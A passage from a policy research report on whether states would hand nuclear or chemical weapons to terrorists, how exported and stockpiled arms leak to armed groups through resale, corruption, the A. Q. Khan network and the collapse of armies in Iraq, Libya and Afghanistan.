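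Press offered a partial answer in the comments beneath *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of the article. The United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them. He argued that very deadly attacks draw in so many investigators, informants and allied governments that a group gains little protection by not claiming responsibility. The rising attribution rate fits his explanation, but it could also be because large, well-known organisations tend to carry out the large attacks. The conclusion holds in either case, because a state would hardly trust a nuclear bomb to an unknown group.

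Conventional bombings may also be a poor guide to a nuclear one. A nuclear explosion would destroy much of the evidence at the scene, and investigators can trace the material scientifically only if they have samples from other countries to compare it with. Lieber and Press reply in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that this kind of forensics was never the main tool. Investigators usually solve terrorist attacks with telephone intercepts, informants and tips from allies. Even hostile governments might help to clear their own names, as Iran and Pakistan did after September 2001. A 2007 article published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute was less confident, at least about relying on technical attribution. It called the prospects for deterrence "uncertain" and recommended that Washington stay vague in public about how it would respond.

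The database covers only the tracing of attacks to groups. To trace groups to their sponsors, Lieber and Press rely on a list of known sponsors, which is reasonable but doesn't measure how often sponsors are identified. They counted six states that sponsored terrorist groups, of which only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They included doubtful links, such as the one between Iran and al-Qaeda, which worked against their own case. Iran has since enriched uranium to 60 percent, so a current list might include two such states, but investigators would still have very few suspects.

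If the victim has a 73 percent chance of identifying the group and a cautious 80 percent chance of then finding the sponsor, the chance of tracing the attack to the sponsor is about 58 percent. Giving the group such a weapon would then make sense only to leaders who expect to gain more than half of what they would lose to retaliation. Since retaliation could end the regime, the argument can hold even if attribution is much less likely than Lieber and Press estimate.

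Lieber and Press argue that a victim would likely retaliate even without being certain who supplied the weapon, though some critics doubt this. If Hezbollah set off a nuclear bomb in Israel, they write, it is hard to imagine Israel holding back because it could not quite prove that Iran had supplied it. Israel's bombing of an alleged Iranian chemical weapons site in June 2025, based on its own intelligence, suggests they are right, though it was part of a wider war.

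### Theft, rogue officers and collapsing states

The threat of retaliation can deter only deliberate transfers. It would not have stopped Smirnov, who stole uranium from his institute to sell so that he could buy a refrigerator. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted Lieber and Press's conclusion but already thought deliberate transfer far-fetched. It considered theft much more likely, given a world stock of about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium and poor security in some of the countries that hold it.

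A guilty government might also pretend that a weapon had been stolen. One reader asked Press whether Pakistan or Iran, whose security services act with some independence, could blame an expendable faction. The reader noted that some part of the Pakistani state had probably sheltered Osama bin Laden, yet the United States had punished the country only lightly. Press replied that any adviser who proposed such a plan to Iran's supreme leader would be hanged, because no sane ruler would stake his life on his enemies' mercy. That is a good answer about a ruler who plans the excuse in advance, but it does not cover an officer who acts alone, perhaps expecting others to suffer the retaliation. Press conceded that a bomb might reach a rogue commander if the Iranian government fell, but said that he and Lieber had studied only deliberate transfers.

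Other writers have tried to extend deterrence to careless governments. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against any state whose material terrorists had used, even if it was stolen. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* also looks for ways to encourage governments to secure their stocks. But threatening the victims of theft gives them a strong reason to hide it, and other countries have the best chance of recovering the material if they are warned promptly. Even without such a threat, Georgia went years without reporting the Sukhumi loss.

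Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Washington has said it would hold any state that helps terrorists obtain nuclear weapons "fully accountable". Robert Litwak, a former White House official, notes in the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that it is highly contentious whether this should apply to negligent states such as Pakistan. In his view, only North Korea might be willing to sell terrorists a bomb or the technology behind one. A seller profits even if the buyer never uses the weapon, and may hope that it won't, which makes the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent. Litwak therefore wanted Washington to warn Pyongyang explicitly that the United States might respond to a sale by overthrowing the regime by non-nuclear means.

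Leah also points out that Lieber and Press assume the material comes from a state, though it might come from a private dealer such as A. Q. Khan. Investigators could then trace it to the right country without knowing whether to blame the government.

### Iran's restraint

Iran is the best test of how sponsors behave. Byman (2008), in *Iran, Terrorism, and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that it had supported dozens of violent groups over more than 25 years and had possessed chemical weapons for over 15, but had not passed any unconventional weapons to terrorists. He expected this restraint to last because the groups were already effective with the weapons they had, Iran had become more cautious in backing them, and its leaders knew that a major escalation would bring American anger and international condemnation.

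Only the last of these is deterrence in Lieber and Press's sense. Byman's point about usefulness may matter just as much. Hezbollah could already threaten Israel with rockets, and a chemical attack would have added little while losing the group sympathy abroad. Restraint could therefore weaken if a sponsor found a chemical weapon that did something rockets could not.

### Reported transfers of incapacitating agents

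Levitt (2024), in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Tehran's Tactical Knockout*, reports that Israeli officials believe "with high confidence" that Iran has supplied proxies in Iraq and Syria with drugs that make people lose consciousness. The drugs are said to be mainly anaesthetics adapted for this purpose by a military programme. In theory, fighters could use them to take prisoners or to cross a guarded border quietly.

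Three incidents have been cited as evidence that Iran supplied chemical agents to its allies. In two chemical attacks near Damascus in 2014, in Irbin and Jobar, victims lost consciousness or became less responsive, which suggested an anaesthetic. But Israel suspects the Syrian government of both attacks, so any Iranian help would have gone to another state. Only the third incident, in Baghdad in October 2019, involved militias. Pro-Iranian fighters were helping Iraqi police put down protests, some protesters passed out in a way that tear gas does not explain, and Iranian tear gas grenades were found at the scene. *The Islamic Republic and its Axis of Resistance's Chemical Weapons Threat*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, confirms that the militias fired Iranian-made tear gas, but describes the export of stronger agents only as a possibility. It is also debatable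 whether the militias were non-state actors that day, since they were working alongside the police.

Levitt does not treat the incidents as proof. He writes that Iran "could—or perhaps already has" provided the agents, whether or not these cases involved them. Israel's later public statements are also hedged. Wax (2025), Israel's deputy ambassador in The Hague, told the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty that Iran "appears to have produced" such munitions. Later that year, Israel (2025) told the treaty's members that it had "grounds to believe" proxies had received the munitions, and that the proxies "may" already have used them in Iraq and Syria, according to intelligence based on reports and pictures.

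*Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds that Israel has information about Iran training Hezbollah's elite Radwan Force in chemical weapons, and that Israeli troops found chemicals, sedatives and gas masks. The foundation, a Washington think tank, favours military strikes on Iran's programme but acknowledges that any government's estimates need scrutiny. Sedatives and gas masks fit a plan to drug and kidnap people, but a group could obtain both without a state weapons programme. A captured munition that independent laboratories could test would be much stronger evidence.

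Independent inspectors are unlikely to settle the matter. Iran (2025) called American allegations about its chemical activities baseless and said hundreds of inspections had confirmed its activities were peaceful. But the treaty body cannot enter an undeclared site if the government refuses. Members can demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspected site, but none ever has, partly because they fear refusal or a retaliatory demand. American and Israeli officials agree that Iran has filled weapons with these agents, but the claim that militias received them comes mainly from Israel.

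The accusations became more urgent in late 2026, but no better documented. In November, Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons against regional adversaries* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Israel had warned Washington of possible Iranian chemical attacks, by missile or with chemical agents smuggled into another country. Some American officials were alarmed, while others suspected that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to restart the war. A regional official said Israel had given Gulf governments its conclusions without supporting evidence. Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi denied the claims and accused Israel of trying to deceive the United States into another war, according to Antiwar.com's *Iran's Araghchi Slams Israel Over Chemical Weapons Claims* (2026). Israel's warnings concerned what Iran itself might do. In The Jerusalem Post's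 *Iran's chemical, biological weapons programs may pose global threat* (2026) that same week, an analyst at United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group, still said the weapons could reach proxies.

A transfer to Iraqi militias or Hezbollah is therefore plausible but unproven. If it happened, Byman's forecast was too optimistic. Lieber and Press's argument would still largely hold, because it concerns weapons that kill so many people that no victim could ignore their use.

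### Weapons that are harder to trace

Incapacitating agents may kill few people, so a victim has less reason than after a nuclear attack to launch a huge investigation or a devastating response. Doctors and vets use many of the same drugs, and Levitt notes that this and the use of proxies give Iran several layers of deniability. Both p and C are therefore lower than for a nuclear bomb, so a much smaller gain could make supplying the agents worthwhile to a sponsor.

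Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. A deadly outbreak would provoke a search as intense as the one after a nuclear attack, but investigators might at first think it was natural, and many laboratories may hold the same strain. The FBI took seven years to trace the 2001 anthrax letters. A state that gave a group a pathogen could therefore hope for a better chance of escaping detection than one that gave it uranium. The skill needed to use biological weapons and the danger that a disease would spread back to the sponsor are more convincing explanations than fear of retaliation for why no state is known to have given them to a proxy.

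Software is harder still to trace to a supplier. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* explains that every attribution of a cyber attack carries some uncertainty, although attackers cannot be sure of staying hidden either. Even when investigators identify the attacker, they may not learn who supplied the tool, because passing on a copy removes nothing from the supplier's stock. Most cyber attacks also kill nobody, so a state that supplies the tools faces little threat of the ruinous retaliation that is the main deterrent to giving proxies nuclear weapons.

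## Resale of exported weapons and technology

A government that licenses an ordinary export relies on the buyer to keep the goods. Unlike a government that knowingly arms a proxy, it may not learn for years that someone else has them. Most of the state-sponsored diversion that arms tracers have documented began with a lawful sale to a government that passed the weapons on.

### The paperwork of a sale, and how people get round it

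*Weapons of the Islamic State* (Conflict Armament Research, 2017) describes a Bulgarian sale of rockets to Saudi Arabia in 2014 that followed the usual steps. In July the Saudi defence ministry signed an end-user certificate stating that the rockets were for its land forces and promising not to re-export, lend or rent them without written permission. The application for a Bulgarian export licence included this certificate, and the rockets left in December. For some other sales, Bulgaria also held a delivery verification certificate, which confirms that the goods have arrived. Under European Union (EU) rules, member states must consider whether a buyer has kept earlier promises about re-export before they license a sale.

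A telephone call might have exposed the forged papers behind the Nicaraguan rifle shipment, but calling to check is less useful when officials in the issuing office are helping the trafficker. *Under the Radar*, a study by Picard and Goodman (2025) for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, describes a British trafficker accused of bringing 66 American and Israeli weapons into Panama while the country banned such imports. He reportedly got falsified import documents with the help of Panamanian officials, including the head of the directorate that grants the permits.

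United Nations experts reported in 2018 that Yemen's defence ministry had authorised the son of a sanctioned arms trafficker to import hundreds of thousands of small arms and light weapons and millions of rounds of ammunition. The documents were genuine and listed Yemen's armed forces as the only recipient. The experts thought, however, that the order was larger than the Houthi-aligned forces needed, and that the trafficker probably wanted the weapons for his regional business. An exporter would have found nothing wrong with the signature, but might have refused the order after comparing it with the size of the army. Four of the six countries to which the ministry had addressed documents said they never received them.

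Bribery can allow weapons to leak on a much larger scale. In 2023 Paraguay arrested several senior officials, most of them from the defence ministry's arms-importing agency. They allegedly took bribes to let a car parts company import 43,000 weapons from Croatia, the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Turkey over three years. According to the authorities, the company then sold guns to Brazilian criminal groups. Its owner and his wife say they are innocent. Investigators linked seized guns to the company because several still had their serial numbers.

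Weapons can also leak after a state buys them in good faith, when its soldiers or police sell them from official stocks. Colombian prosecutors allege that a network of soldiers sold a guerrilla faction more than 150,000 rounds of ammunition and 2,000 grenades between 2019 and 2021, for over $450,000. The main defendant reportedly admitted taking part but said that other soldiers had threatened his family.

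### How often corruption is involved

Picard and Goodman collected more than 400 such cases from 70 countries, most of them from 2017 to 2024. In more than 350, officials, soldiers or police stole state-owned weapons for private gain. The researchers counted 318 cases while weapons were in use or in storage, 61 during international transfers and 17 during production, though a case can fall into more than one stage. Most of the thieves were junior, but middle-ranking or senior officials took part in at least 53 cases, often involving large quantities. Traffickers allegedly paid bribes in 37 cases, most often to police.

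The researchers scored the evidence for each case from 1 to 4. They discarded most cases that scored 2 and every case that scored 1, which meant the source lacked direct knowledge or had an obvious political motive. The average was about 3, which means a specific accusation from a well-informed source, with some supporting evidence. Many of the cases are therefore well-founded allegations that no court has tested.

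The study covers only corrupt diversion, not battlefield capture, accidental loss or weapons that governments hand over for reasons of state, so it cannot show what share of all leaks corruption causes. Most cases came from a database of public reports that covers Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa better than the Middle East or East Asia. The study also counts cases rather than weapons, so a police officer's sale of one pistol counts as much as the diversion of 43,000 guns in Paraguay. Most cases occur in the stockroom, but most weapons are not necessarily lost there.

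Transparency International has rated the controls in the defence ministries of 32 of the 70 countries. In more than 70 percent of those 32, the state either fails to investigate abuses even when the evidence is clear or investigates so superficially that punishment is rare. Half either have no law that helps defence staff report corruption or do not effectively protect those who do. Officials learned of the diversion from a tip-off in at least ten cases, so protecting informants may be one of the cheaper safeguards.

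### From Eastern European factories to Islamic State

Honest record-keeping in the exporting country does not help prevent diversion when the buyer is a government that intends to pass the weapons on. The best evidence comes from arms recovered from Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. From July 2014 to November 2017, investigators from Conflict Armament Research followed the forces fighting the group and examined 1,832 weapons and 40,984 rounds and other items of ammunition that those forces had captured.

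Tracing a weapon is simple but slow. Investigators photograph its serial number, or the lot number of a batch of ammunition, and ask the country of manufacture who bought it. They then ask the buyer the same question, and so on until somebody has no record or does not answer. They also compare the serial numbers of weapons in the sample. Almost half of the weapons had numbers close to those of other, identical weapons, forming 240 sets that had probably left the factory, and perhaps the country, together.

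Islamic State captured much of its arsenal from the Iraqi and Syrian armies. Another part came from weapons that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought abroad and supplied to Syrian opposition groups through Jordan and Turkey. Bulgaria and Romania confirmed that they had sold rockets, missiles and machine guns to the United States Army, and Bulgaria confirmed similar sales to Saudi Arabia. In most of the American cases and all of the Saudi ones, the buyer had promised not to pass the weapons on without the seller's consent, but neither buyer asked for it.

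In the fastest case, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the US Army on 12 December 2015 through an American dealer, Kiesler Police Supply. By 9 February 2016, at most 59 days later, Iraqi police had recovered the empty tube from Islamic State in Ramadi. The missile had apparently gone to one of the warring parties in Syria and then across the border into Iraq. Later that year a Syrian rebel group, Jaysh al-Nasr, published photographs of its fighters with a missile from the same lot, whose serial number was only 79 higher.

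Islamic State acquired some exported weapons by capturing them from a group the United States had armed and trained. Romania delivered 9,252 rockets to the US Army in December 2014. In late June 2016 Islamic State fought off an attack by the US-backed group, the New Syrian Army, and in July it released a video of what it had captured, including a crate with the same lot number as the Romanian rockets. Iraqi forces had recovered rockets from that lot near Fallujah in late June, and investigators later found more in Tal Afar and Mosul.

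Some resales did not break the terms of the original sale. In 2002 and 2003, Romania sold thousands of rifles and rockets to an American company, United International Supplies, under import certificates that did not forbid resale. More than a decade later, Islamic State had some of these weapons. Conflict Armament Research concluded that such certificates do little to prevent diversion.

Resale made more difference to Islamic State's supply of rockets than to its supply of guns. Its rifles and machine guns were mostly old, and fewer than 2 percent had been made in 2010 or later. The group used up ammunition much faster than guns, so it needed fresh supplies, and nearly 40 percent of its most common anti-armour rockets in Iraq had been made between 2014 and 2017. EU countries had made almost a fifth of these newer rockets, which the group fired at US-backed troops.

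### The limits of tracing

A successful trace proves that one item passed through one buyer's hands, but the traces together do not show what share of an arsenal came by that route. Conflict Armament Research traced only some of the items it saw, choosing those that looked significant. It could trace few loose cartridges because manufacturers usually print the lot number only on the box, and small-calibre rounds made up almost 93 percent of the ammunition in the sample. Investigators also saw only what was left when they arrived, and they suspected that soldiers had already taken some captured American rifles, which fighters prize. The recorded share of weapons from American manufacturers, 2 percent, may therefore be too low.

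Lot numbers can also mislead. Investigators found Yugoslav rockets with lot numbers that matched stock Slovenia had sent to Slovakia for destruction in 2005, but Slovakia confirmed that a company there had destroyed everything it received. The most likely explanation is that several former Yugoslav countries had inherited parts of the same lots. Most of those countries had not answered the investigators.

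The larger problem is that neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia had replied to the requests about the resold weapons when the study came out, so the investigators could usually trace a weapon only to its last lawful buyer. They inferred the rest from short timelines, matching lots and photographs. They could seldom tell whether a rebel group had lost a weapon in battle, sold it or brought it along when its fighters changed sides, and they could not rule out direct supply to Islamic State from Jordanian or Turkish territory. Some rockets had also been removed from their factory packaging and sealed in identical plastic bags, perhaps to hide their origin or merely to keep them dry.

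Serial numbers do little to stop a resale, but they make it possible to assign blame afterwards. The EU's rule about past promises gives exporters a reason to act on that blame, though a small exporter that depends on American protection would find it hard to refuse the US Army.

### Khan's nuclear network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan dealt largely in designs and contacts with suppliers, which, unlike a rocket, he could sell repeatedly. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for an engineering firm that served Urenco, a consortium set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium. Urenco used centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the light U-235 isotope from the heavier U-238. Khan spoke German and Dutch, so he helped translate design documents, and in 1974 he spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious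 and reported him, to little effect. In December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with knowledge of the designs and of the firms that made the parts.

A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. By then he was running Pakistan's enrichment programme at Kahuta, near Islamabad. His buyers had gone to many of Urenco's suppliers and ordered components separately, often through intermediaries who stated a harmless purpose for the order. Many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses, so export officials who looked at one order at a time had little reason to object.

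In the 1980s, Khan and the middlemen who had bought nuclear technology for Pakistan began selling it to other countries. Associates offered Iran centrifuge designs and parts at a meeting in Dubai in 1987, and Iran bought more in the 1990s. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoir of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the network was exposed. Libya, the most ambitious customer, began ordering equipment in 1997 for a plant of about 10,000 centrifuges, and it also received documents describing a nuclear weapon. The package cost about $100 million. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, coordinated orders from workshops in several countries, including a Malaysian factory whose owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

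American and British intelligence had been watching A. Q. Khan's network for years and had recruited Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised its work in Malaysia. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, which was already negotiating with London and Washington, renounced its weapons programmes that December and gave inspectors evidence about its suppliers. Inspectors in Iran were also finding signs of a link to Pakistan. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's approval. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

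Khan's sales are therefore hard to classify. He later said the Pakistani army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, which Musharraf denied. If Khan was right, that sale was one state supplying another. The Libyan deal looks much more like private business, since the network made most of the goods outside Pakistan and its members kept much of the money. In either case, informants revealed the connections between orders that export controls had missed.

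Intelligence services could not undo the sales. American aircraft flew Libya's most sensitive equipment to Tennessee, but Iran based its first working centrifuges on the design Khan had supplied and went on to build thousands. Swiss investigators found electronic copies of weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinner family. The Swiss government had the files destroyed but could not know who else had copies.

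### Two scientists and al-Qaeda

Khan's known customers were governments. Pakistani nuclear expertise came closest to reaching a terrorist group in August 2001, when two retired scientists met Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Afghanistan. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood had held senior posts in Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed was a former colleague. They had founded a charity that worked in Afghanistan under the Taliban, which gave them a reason to be there.

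According to accounts of the two men's later questioning, al-Qaeda's leaders wanted help with nuclear weapons and claimed to have obtained some radioactive material through Uzbek militants. Mahmood told them that the material would not make a nuclear bomb, and the discussion produced nothing more concrete than a rough sketch. Neither man had designed weapons. Pakistan detained both in October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, and later released them without trial. The United States and the United Nations froze their assets.

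The meeting does not show that al-Qaeda was close to a bomb, because the group had no suitable material and the scientists lacked the skills to make a weapon from it. Al-Qaeda also lost its Afghan bases within months, so nobody can say whether the scientists might have introduced it to more useful colleagues. The meeting is still troubling because export controls do not cover conversations, and retired experts no longer work alongside colleagues who might notice a change in their behaviour.

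### Checking on weapons after delivery

Exporters of weapons, at least, can inspect them after delivery, and the United States has two programmes for doing so. According to the State Department's inspector general (OIG), the Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers arms that Washington supplies government to government, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers those that American companies sell directly. The most sensitive items, such as Stingers, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night-vision equipment, get "enhanced" monitoring. Inspectors assess the recipient's storage sites and count the items by serial number when they arrive and every year after that.

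Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely strained that system. The US embassy in Kyiv closed, and the American staff responsible for counting the weapons could not begin even limited counts until July. They worked at first from supply hubs in neighbouring countries. In December the Defense Department changed its rules so that Ukrainian forces, some using barcode scanners, could count the weapons themselves and report the results.

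The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the share of sensitive items with overdue inventories fell from 60 percent in June 2023 (items worth $1 billion) to 12 percent in May 2024 (items worth $200 million), while the total value of sensitive items rose from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion. An overdue inventory means that nobody has recently confirmed that an item is there, not that it is missing.

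Weapons that reached Ukraine through a third country were harder to follow. American law requires an ally to get permission before it gives away American-made arms, but the State Department did not always report these transfers to the officials who had to count the weapons. The inspector general found no inventory record for 30 percent of the sensitive items that had arrived this way. GAO found that neither the State Department nor the Pentagon checked whether such transfers had arrived. It also reported that the Pentagon had never formally assessed whether letting Ukrainians report on their own stocks worked, according to The Washington Times (2024). WTTL's *State Department OIG releases review on end-use monitoring in Ukraine* reports that the State Department's embassy in Kyiv carried out few checks in person.

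War alone does not explain the gaps in tracking US-supplied weapons. By November 2024 the Pentagon had records for 44 percent of the closely monitored items it had supplied to Israel, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages as well as the fighting. Ukraine appears to have done better despite daily bombardment, though the figures for the two countries may not be exactly comparable.

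### Whether Western arms leaked from Ukraine

In the first months of the war in Ukraine, the head of Interpol was among those who feared that Western arms would reach criminals in Europe, according to AFP's *'No proof' of mass diversion of Ukraine arms to criminals* (2025). In October 2023, a Russian diplomat at the United Nations said that 20 percent of the weapons were going astray.

*Weapons Compass* (Schroeder, Fedirko and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Small Arms Survey and a Ukrainian research centre, tested such claims using official reports and photographs of 2,587 weapons seizures in Ukraine in 2023 and 2024. It focused on hand grenades and shoulder-fired rockets. Police seized both often, and the Survey already knew which models had circulated illegally before the invasion. If large numbers of weapons had leaked from Ukrainian depots, many new Western models should therefore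 have appeared among those seized.

The seizures show little sign that Western weapons were stolen in bulk. Western models made up 437 of the 4,129 grenades the researchers could identify (11 percent) and 50 of the 232 rockets (22 percent). They turned up in almost every region, but usually one or two at a time. The size of the seizures is better evidence than the percentages, because someone stealing from a depot would take whole crates. Of 46 seizures with at least ten grenades of the same model, only two involved Western ones. The photographs showed only one Western portable missile, a British anti-tank weapon.

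The researchers also found little support for stories that weapons had been smuggled out of Ukraine. A weapon that a Mexican news outlet identified as a Javelin from Ukraine was a different weapon that had circulated in Latin America for years, and an Interpol official said that reports of Ukrainian arms in Finland and Spain had proved false. Euromaidan Press (2024) reported that the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, had separately found no evidence of weapons flowing from Ukraine to Europe. Defense One (2024) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had not found systematic diversion of key weapons either.

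These findings rest on what the authorities caught, so they would miss skilled smugglers. The Ukrainian police had also blurred most of the markings in their photographs, and the researchers did not collect reports systematically in 2022, when the deliveries were most hurried. In October 2024, Ukrainian officers at a checkpoint in the Donetsk region stopped a vehicle with military number plates that was carrying 27 Western anti-aircraft missiles and 18 Javelins. The driver lacked the required documents, and the incident remains unexplained. It may have been a careless delivery to the front, which would not be unusual there. If it was theft, it was many times larger than all other known cases involving Western missiles combined.

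Present evidence suggests that the leak from Ukraine was small. American monitoring can explain only part of this, since many records were missing during those years. Ukraine's own need for the weapons probably mattered more. Soldiers who expect to use a missile have a strong reason to keep it, which was less true of the Afghan party leaders who sold Stingers. The Ukrainian authorities also prosecuted minor lapses, including those of soldiers who had failed to document their use of Javelins and a dentist who let a military unit store arms in his garage and did not have them removed afterwards.

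That protection may weaken when the fighting stops and the weapons are no longer immediately needed. Small Arms Survey's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) warns that lost, abandoned and informally stockpiled weapons could feed illegal markets over the long term. These include arms that Ukrainian troops took from Russian forces and never registered, which are not in any exporter's inventory.

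## Capture and looting of state arsenals

An army that collapses can lose more weapons in a week than thieves and corrupt officers would take in decades. Custody fails at every depot at once, and nobody is left to correct the loss, even though everyone can see it. Fighters who overrun a depot get whatever is inside, usually including a great deal they cannot use, whereas thieves choose what to steal and governments choose what to send their proxies.

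Once the guards and record-keepers have gone, the main obstacle left for the captors is making the equipment work. Armed groups gained very different arsenals from the collapses in Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011, the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014 and Afghanistan in 2021, but simple weapons and vehicles did most of the later damage in every case.

### Iraq's depots in 2003

Before the American-led invasion of March 2003, Iraq had spread hundreds of thousands of tons of munitions around the country. American commanders pressed on to Baghdad instead of leaving troops to guard the depots. GAO's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007) traces that choice to the war plan. The planners assumed that Iraqi army units would surrender intact and provide security, that organised resistance was unlikely, and that most of the Iraqi government would stay in place. They prepared no alternative. Most Iraqi soldiers went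 home instead of surrendering, and in May the occupation authority formally dissolved the army.

Looters concentrated on the storage areas. They were so thorough that American assessors suspected organised groups, probably with help from Iraqi military personnel. In early 2004, reviewers rated most of 401 Iraqi sites as low vulnerability, but only because their owners had abandoned them or looters had already emptied them. The United States did not start a central programme to destroy the munitions until August 2003. By late 2006 that programme had received more than $1 billion and, together with military disposal teams, had dealt with over 417,000 tons. GAO could not say whether thousands or millions of tons remained.

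Explosives need no crew or spare parts. Insurgents typically used looted munitions in their roadside bombs, and by 2005 these bombs were causing about half of all American combat casualties in Iraq. From 2004 to 2006 the US Defense Department spent about $4.9 billion on countering them, more than four times what the clearance programme had received.

The looters also took thousands of portable anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots*, Iraq had itself looted more than 3,000 of them from Kuwait in 1990. In November 2004 American military intelligence estimated that 4,000 of Iraq's missiles were still missing, and tripled its estimate of the number on the black market to 6,000. In November 2003 insurgents shot down an American transport helicopter, killing 16 soldiers, and hit a cargo plane leaving Baghdad, which landed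 safely. Nobody has shown which attacks used looted missiles. Iraq's tanks and combat aircraft played almost no part in the insurgency, because they needed crews, fuel and workshops, and American pilots could have found them easily.

### Libya in 2011 and Mosul in 2014

The US State Department estimated that Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya had acquired about 20,000 MANPADS. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011, but no foreign army was there to guard his arms depots, and militias and local people emptied them. By early 2012, American and Libyan teams had found and disabled about 5,000 of the missiles, and air strikes had destroyed an unknown number.

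The looted missiles did less harm than Western governments had feared. Most were ageing SA-7s. Libya had also bought the much more modern Russian SA-24, but in a version mounted on vehicles. Firing it from the shoulder requires a separate hand-held unit, which the manufacturer said it had not sold to Libya.

Rifles, machine guns and explosives did more damage. Tuareg fighters who had served Gaddafi took weapons home to northern Mali and began a rebellion there in January 2012. The Tuareg had rebelled several times before, but these weapons made this rebellion much stronger. Jihadist groups soon pushed them aside and held the north until French troops arrived a year later. Libya also became a route for arms from elsewhere. In February 2022, security forces in Niger stopped a convoy that had reportedly come from southern Libya. Hamer points out in *Tracing Illicit Weapons in the Sahel* that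 the guns on board were less than five years old, so they could not have come from Gaddafi's stores.

In June 2014 Islamic State took Mosul from Iraqi army and police units that greatly outnumbered its fighters on paper. Haider al-Abadi, who became Iraq's prime minister that year, later said that the army had lost 2,300 Humvees, American-made patrol vehicles, in Mosul. The group drove some of them and turned others into armoured car bombs. Because the car bombs were used only once, they needed no spare parts, a lack of which usually limits the use of captured equipment. The group also captured heavy artillery and tanks, which American and allied aircraft targeted from August 2014. Tracing showed that many of its newer rockets came from resold exports rather than from capture.

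### Afghanistan from 2009 to 2026

US auditors warned about poor weapons records in Afghanistan twelve years before the government fell. GAO's *Afghanistan Security* (2009) estimated that the US military lacked complete records for about 87,000 of the 242,000 weapons it had bought and shipped for Afghan forces, or 36 percent. It could not provide serial numbers for some 46,000 of them, and it had serial numbers for the other 41,000 but no record of where they had gone. It also had no reliable records for about 135,000 weapons donated by 21 other countries. Many of the 87,000 weapons may have been with the right soldiers, but the records were too poor to distinguish those from stolen weapons.

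The military responded by ordering monthly inventories of every weapon by serial number. Five years later, SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), an audit by the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, found missing or duplicate information in 43 percent of 474,823 serial-number records. The Afghan police still kept some records by hand. The auditors also found that Afghan forces had over 112,000 more weapons than they needed, mostly AK-47s left over after the army switched to NATO-standard rifles. American officials said they had no authority to take the surplus back, and SIGAR warned that insurgents might get it.

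The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021 as the Afghan army and police dissolved. American troops had removed nearly all of their own major equipment, so most of what the Taliban gained had belonged to the Afghan forces. In 2022 the State Department OIG published the Pentagon's valuation of this equipment, $7.12 billion after allowing for battle losses and ageing. The roughly $84 billion that some politicians have quoted covers all American aid to the Afghan forces since 2005, most of which was not spent on equipment. Auditors had been criticising the equipment records since at least 2009, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon has no idea how much military equipment it actually left*, so even the lower figure is an estimate.

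Vehicles made up $4.12 billion of the total and aircraft $923 million. The 316,260 rifles, machine guns and other weapons were worth only $512 million, about 7 percent of the total, but they have spread furthest.

Aircraft were the hardest to use. According to SIGAR (2025), the Afghan air force had 131 usable American-supplied aircraft two weeks before the Taliban takeover. Afghan pilots flew some abroad, and American troops disabled others at Kabul airport. The Pentagon expected the remaining aircraft and the vehicles to become harder to operate without the American contractors who had maintained them. The Taliban have nevertheless learned to fly some of the aircraft, Ware reported in Stars and Stripes (*Taliban has learned to use some US helicopters, planes left in Afghanistan*). CBS News' *25 years after Sept. 11 attacks, Taliban rules Afghanistan again* (2026) found Taliban forces still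 patrolling Kabul in American armoured vehicles.

The Taliban were a non-state actor when they captured these weapons but now govern Afghanistan in practice, so any weapons that pass from their stores to another armed group are a second leak. The BBC reported in 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the Taliban had taken control of about a million weapons and pieces of equipment, and that half had since been lost, sold or smuggled to militant groups. Arab News' *Half a million weapons lost or smuggled after Taliban takeover in Afghanistan* adds that Taliban officials reportedly told a closed United Nations meeting that half was "unaccounted for".

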